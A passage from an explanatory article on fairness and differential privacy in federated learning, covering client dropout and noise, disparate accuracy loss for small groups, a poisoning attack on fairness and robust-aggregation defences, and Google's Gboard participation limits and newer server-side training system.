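The noise doesn't depend on how many clients report, so each lost update makes it larger relative to the average update. The noise in the average is $zC/1000$ with 1,000 updates and $zC/700$, or 43% more, with 700. The server could instead always divide by the expected 1,000, as one version of McMahan and colleagues' algorithm does. That keeps the noise at $zC/1000$ but shrinks the average update by 30%, so the ratio between them is no better.

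Google's system counts a round only if a minimum number of phones report back. This avoids the extra noise but gives the operator another reason to select more phones than it needs and close the round early, which puts phones with a lot of data at a disadvantage.

The calculation assumes that people trust the server to add the noise. If they don't, the clients can add it themselves in small portions, as *Dordis* (2022) explains. For example, each of 1,000 clients adds a thousandth of the required variance, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates. If only 700 report, the sum contains 70% of the planned variance. Its standard deviation is then 16% too low, and everyone who reported has weaker protection than promised. Clients could add larger portions in case some drop out, but if all 1,000 report, the sum contains more noise than necessary.

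Local differential privacy avoids the problem because each client adds enough noise to protect itself, whatever the others do. But if 1,000 clients each add noise of $zC$, the total noise is about 32 times as large as when the server adds noise of $zC$ once.

### Small groups lose more accuracy

With enough users, privacy protection need not reduce average accuracy much. McMahan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word using data from 763,430 users, with about 5,000 per round and an $\varepsilon$ of 4.6. Its accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 17.6% without protection, although training took about 60 times as much computation. They also found that the two models treated common words similarly, but this is little evidence of how protection affects people who use rare ones.

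Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, examined which groups lose the most accuracy when privacy protection is added. In their most detailed experiment, they reduced the number of handwritten 8s in MNIST to 500 and left about 6,000 examples of each other digit. Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With clipping and noise, at an $\varepsilon$ of 6.2, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s, and longer training didn't close the gap.

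Clipping or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. Rare digits produce large gradients because the model hasn't learned them yet. These gradients are large enough to overcome the noise if they aren't clipped, and the model can still gradually learn the 8s from clipped gradients if no noise is added. With both, the clipped gradients are about the same size as the noise, and the model learns the 8s poorly.

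Other tests gave similar results for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare groups of animals and plants. But size wasn't the only factor, because the model still recognised reptiles well despite relatively few pictures of them.

These experiments all used one central dataset and clipped the gradient of each example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran a federated test with 80,000 Reddit users. They trained the private model for two to three times as long as the ordinary one, so that both predicted about 18% of words correctly. The private model was less accurate than the ordinary one for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equally accurate for those with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with very small ones. This pattern differs from the paper's summary, which suggests that the private model did steadily worse as vocabulary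 grew. The gain for the smallest vocabularies came largely from people who posted mostly emojis and symbols, all of which the researchers had replaced with a single, easily predicted marker.

In Yu and colleagues' later study of Reddit users, clipping and noise more than doubled the share who would have done better training alone, which is clearer evidence of harm to individual clients.

More recent federated studies mostly measure gaps between classes or demographic groups. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) tested a method that limits such gaps within each client and across the whole federation. When very strict privacy protection ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) was added, the gap within clients grew from 0.019 to 0.076 and the overall gap from 0.015 to 0.072. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 82%, so it gave no sign of this change. With FedAvg, the gaps were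 0.287 and 0.215, so even the larger gaps under privacy protection were about a third of that or less. However, FedAvg was three percentage points more accurate.

Ozturk (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, had clients randomly change some of their data before training. As protection became stronger, overall accuracy fell and the model's predictions became unbalanced between classes. However, *FedPF* (2025) reports that a model trained under a fairness constraint performed best at a medium level of privacy, though its hardware test had only six clients. There is good evidence that privacy protection can harm small groups, but the size of the effect on real phones is largely unknown.

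### Extra weight needs extra noise

Giving badly served clients more weight works poorly with differential privacy. Suppose a client with a high loss should count five times as much as the others. If it multiplies its update by five before clipping, clipping removes most of the difference. If it multiplies after clipping, it can change the sum by $5C$ instead of $C$, so the noise has to be five times as large to protect the client equally well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note the same problem for methods that repeat or overweight rare examples.

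Inverse-probability weighting would require even more noise, 50 times as much for a phone that takes part in 2% of rounds. MIFA has a different problem because it reuses each stored update in every round, so even a phone that reports once affects many published versions of the model.

*Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) notes that the original papers on q-FFL and Ditto didn't examine how differential privacy affects their results. In *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, Xue and Yu (2026) study differential privacy together with fairness between demographic groups. They divide the resulting loss of accuracy into parts. One part, which they call the private cost of fairness, is in addition to the losses that privacy and fairness would each cause separately.

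### Attackers and unusual clients can look alike

*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) describes an attack on fairness. A malicious client predicts the other clients' updates and chooses its own so that the average becomes a model of its choice. A drug company could use this to make a shared model fail on its competitors' products. On CIFAR-10, the attack opened a gap of about 85 percentage points between the classes the attacker favoured and the rest. Defending the model against attackers can also exclude clients with rare data.

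Two common defences kept that gap to about 6 points. Krum discards models that lie far from the others, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. But Rance and Svoboda also show that these defences can harm an honest client when nobody is attacking. They split a simple logical task among six clients so that only one had examples of a certain input. Plain averaging learned the task perfectly. With either defence, accuracy stayed at 100% for the five similar clients but fell to 50% for the sixth, because the server treated its unusual model as an attack. Fair averaging can't fix this, because the server has already discarded the information it would need.

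The example is extreme by design. On census data, the two defences widened the gap between common and uncommon cases by only about 0.5 and 2 points. A third defence, clipping with weak noise, widened it by 52 points and didn't stop the attack on CIFAR-10. It also cut overall accuracy on the census task from 85% to 76%, roughly what a model would score by always predicting the more common income class. The model had probably stopped working properly, so the 52-point increase isn't a good guide to what clipping and noise normally do.

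Rance and Svoboda argue that no defence based on spotting unusual models can always distinguish rare data from an attack, since both can produce the same update. Their argument is convincing for a server that receives only updates. Secure aggregation prevents the server from running Krum or the trimmed mean, so these defences can't exclude clients with rare data, but the server has less protection against attackers.

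### Limits on how often a phone takes part

A phone that takes part in many rounds has more influence than one that takes part once, but it also reveals more about its owner. Google measures this privacy loss as zCDP, where a lower number means stronger protection. In the simplest scheme, which adds new noise in each round, taking part eight times produces eight times the loss of taking part once. People with good wi-fi who charge their phones regularly therefore tend to be better represented but lose more privacy.

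To protect privacy, Google began limiting how often each phone can take part in training. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google released a Spanish next-word model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022 and has since required differential privacy for all new keyboard language models. After contributing, a phone must wait a fixed time, usually two to six days, before it can take part again. The strength of the guarantee depends on the amount of noise, the number of training rounds, the maximum number of times any phone took part and the minimum number of rounds between its contributions. For the Spanish model, a longer wait and slightly fewer rounds reduced the zCDP value from 0.81 to 0.35, where lower means stronger privacy.

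The table shows some of Xu and colleagues' next-word models. The fourth column is the total number of contributions (6,500 per round) divided by the estimated number of phones.

| Language | Phones (millions) | Rounds | Contributions per phone | Maximum for one phone | zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 | 530 | 4.2 | 8 | 1.86 |
| German (Germany) | 3.24 | 930 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.48 |
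| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 | 1,900 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English (India) | 7.72 | 1,290 | 1.1 | 6 | 1.14 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 | 3,600 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.45 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 | 1,360 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.25 |

The limit on how often each phone can contribute makes it harder for phones that are always available to dominate. In the US model, no phone could contribute more than twice. Unlike RBCS-F, the limit doesn't guarantee each phone a minimum level of participation, so a phone that never gets a turn still has no influence.

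Speakers of less common languages get weaker privacy protection for the same amount of training. The model for Portugal had fewer than a million phones to draw on, so each had to contribute more often, and the privacy guarantee was weaker even though training was short. Other factors also matter, since the Indian English model had a weaker guarantee than the German one despite having more than twice as many phones. Xu and colleagues note that only a few models came close to the longest possible interval between a phone's contributions.

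People also differ in how much privacy they want. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) lets them choose a level and adjusts how often the server selects them to match. Compared with applying the strictest level to everyone, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.2% on identically distributed data and 5.7% on non-identical data. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) also favors clients with looser requirements, but doesn't exclude the others. Such methods improve the shared model on average but give people who ask for more privacy less influence over it. If they ask because their data are unusual or sensitive, the model learns less from the examples it would need to serve them.

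Even clients with the same settings can face different risks. *FinP* (2025) tries to even out clients' exposure to attacks that infer whose data the model learned from. It reduced one measure of inequality in this risk from 0.28 to 0.12, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.6% to 78.5%.

### Google's new system hears from more phones

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how many phones Google's previous system left out. During the 38 days it spent training a Japanese keyboard model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning they were charging, were on wi-fi and had enough battery. Only 8.5 million, or 24%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to be selected.

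The new system moves training from the phone to Google's servers. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, with a policy listing the programs allowed to use it. The servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. A separate key service, also protected, releases the decryption keys only to the listed programs. Google publishes these programs, so outsiders can check how they clip updates and add noise.

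For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Interruptions caused few failures, because preparing an upload takes much less work than training. Most available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. Since the server has all the data before training starts, it can give each phone an equal number of turns and space those turns as far apart as possible.

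This also improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the most active phone took part eight times in the old system and three times in the new one. The new system therefore needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to give a privacy guarantee that would have required 9.54 in the old one. In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, a model with a third of the previous model's zCDP did about as well as the previous one on typing speed and on how often people corrected its suggestions.

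For phones that meet the conditions, this removes much of the disadvantage of a slow processor or a short charging time. But it doesn't help a phone that is never on wi-fi, and the published results don't show accuracy for different groups of users. The largest model trained so far has 10 million parameters. The data also leave the phone, though only in encrypted form, which departs from the original idea of federated learning. Users have to trust the protected hardware, which has known weaknesses.

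### The private facts that fairness methods need

Correcting unequal influence requires information about clients, and much of it is sensitive. A phone's dataset size shows how much its owner types, and a clinic's may show how many patients have a certain disease. A high loss suggests that someone's data are unusual. Records of when a phone is charging and on wi-fi can reveal when its owner sleeps, and a persistently slow connection may indicate a rural or poor household. Correcting for participation over time also requires keeping a record for each phone.

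The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) with Spain's data protection agency. The paper warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data or find out whether a particular record was included, so the paper calls for a technical and legal assessment in each case. It describes the technology and isn't an official policy position.

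Keeping data apart also makes bias harder to detect. Nobody can compare the clients' records or check the combined dataset, so each client has to monitor and rebalance its own data. One suggestion is for the server to request statistics about local datasets and use them to set the weights. The EDPS treats statistical similarity between clients as a sign of good data, to some extent. Weights set this way have the same drawback as other similarity-based weights: a clinic with rare cases would have to disclose facts about its patients and might then lose influence because of them.

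Measuring fairness reveals less about individual clients than correcting unfairness does, because the usual measures need only totals across clients. If each client sends its accuracy and the square of its accuracy through secure aggregation, the server can calculate the variance across clients without seeing any individual result. The server can also estimate accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients if each client adds 1 to the count for its accuracy range, such as 60% to 65%, and the server sees only the total for each range.

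Differential privacy can protect these counts too, if there are enough clients. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 in each count hardly matters in a federation of 10,000 phones, where the worst-served tenth contains 1,000. In a federation of ten hospitals, the same noise would hide the result completely, so the hospitals would have to show their accuracies to someone they trust.
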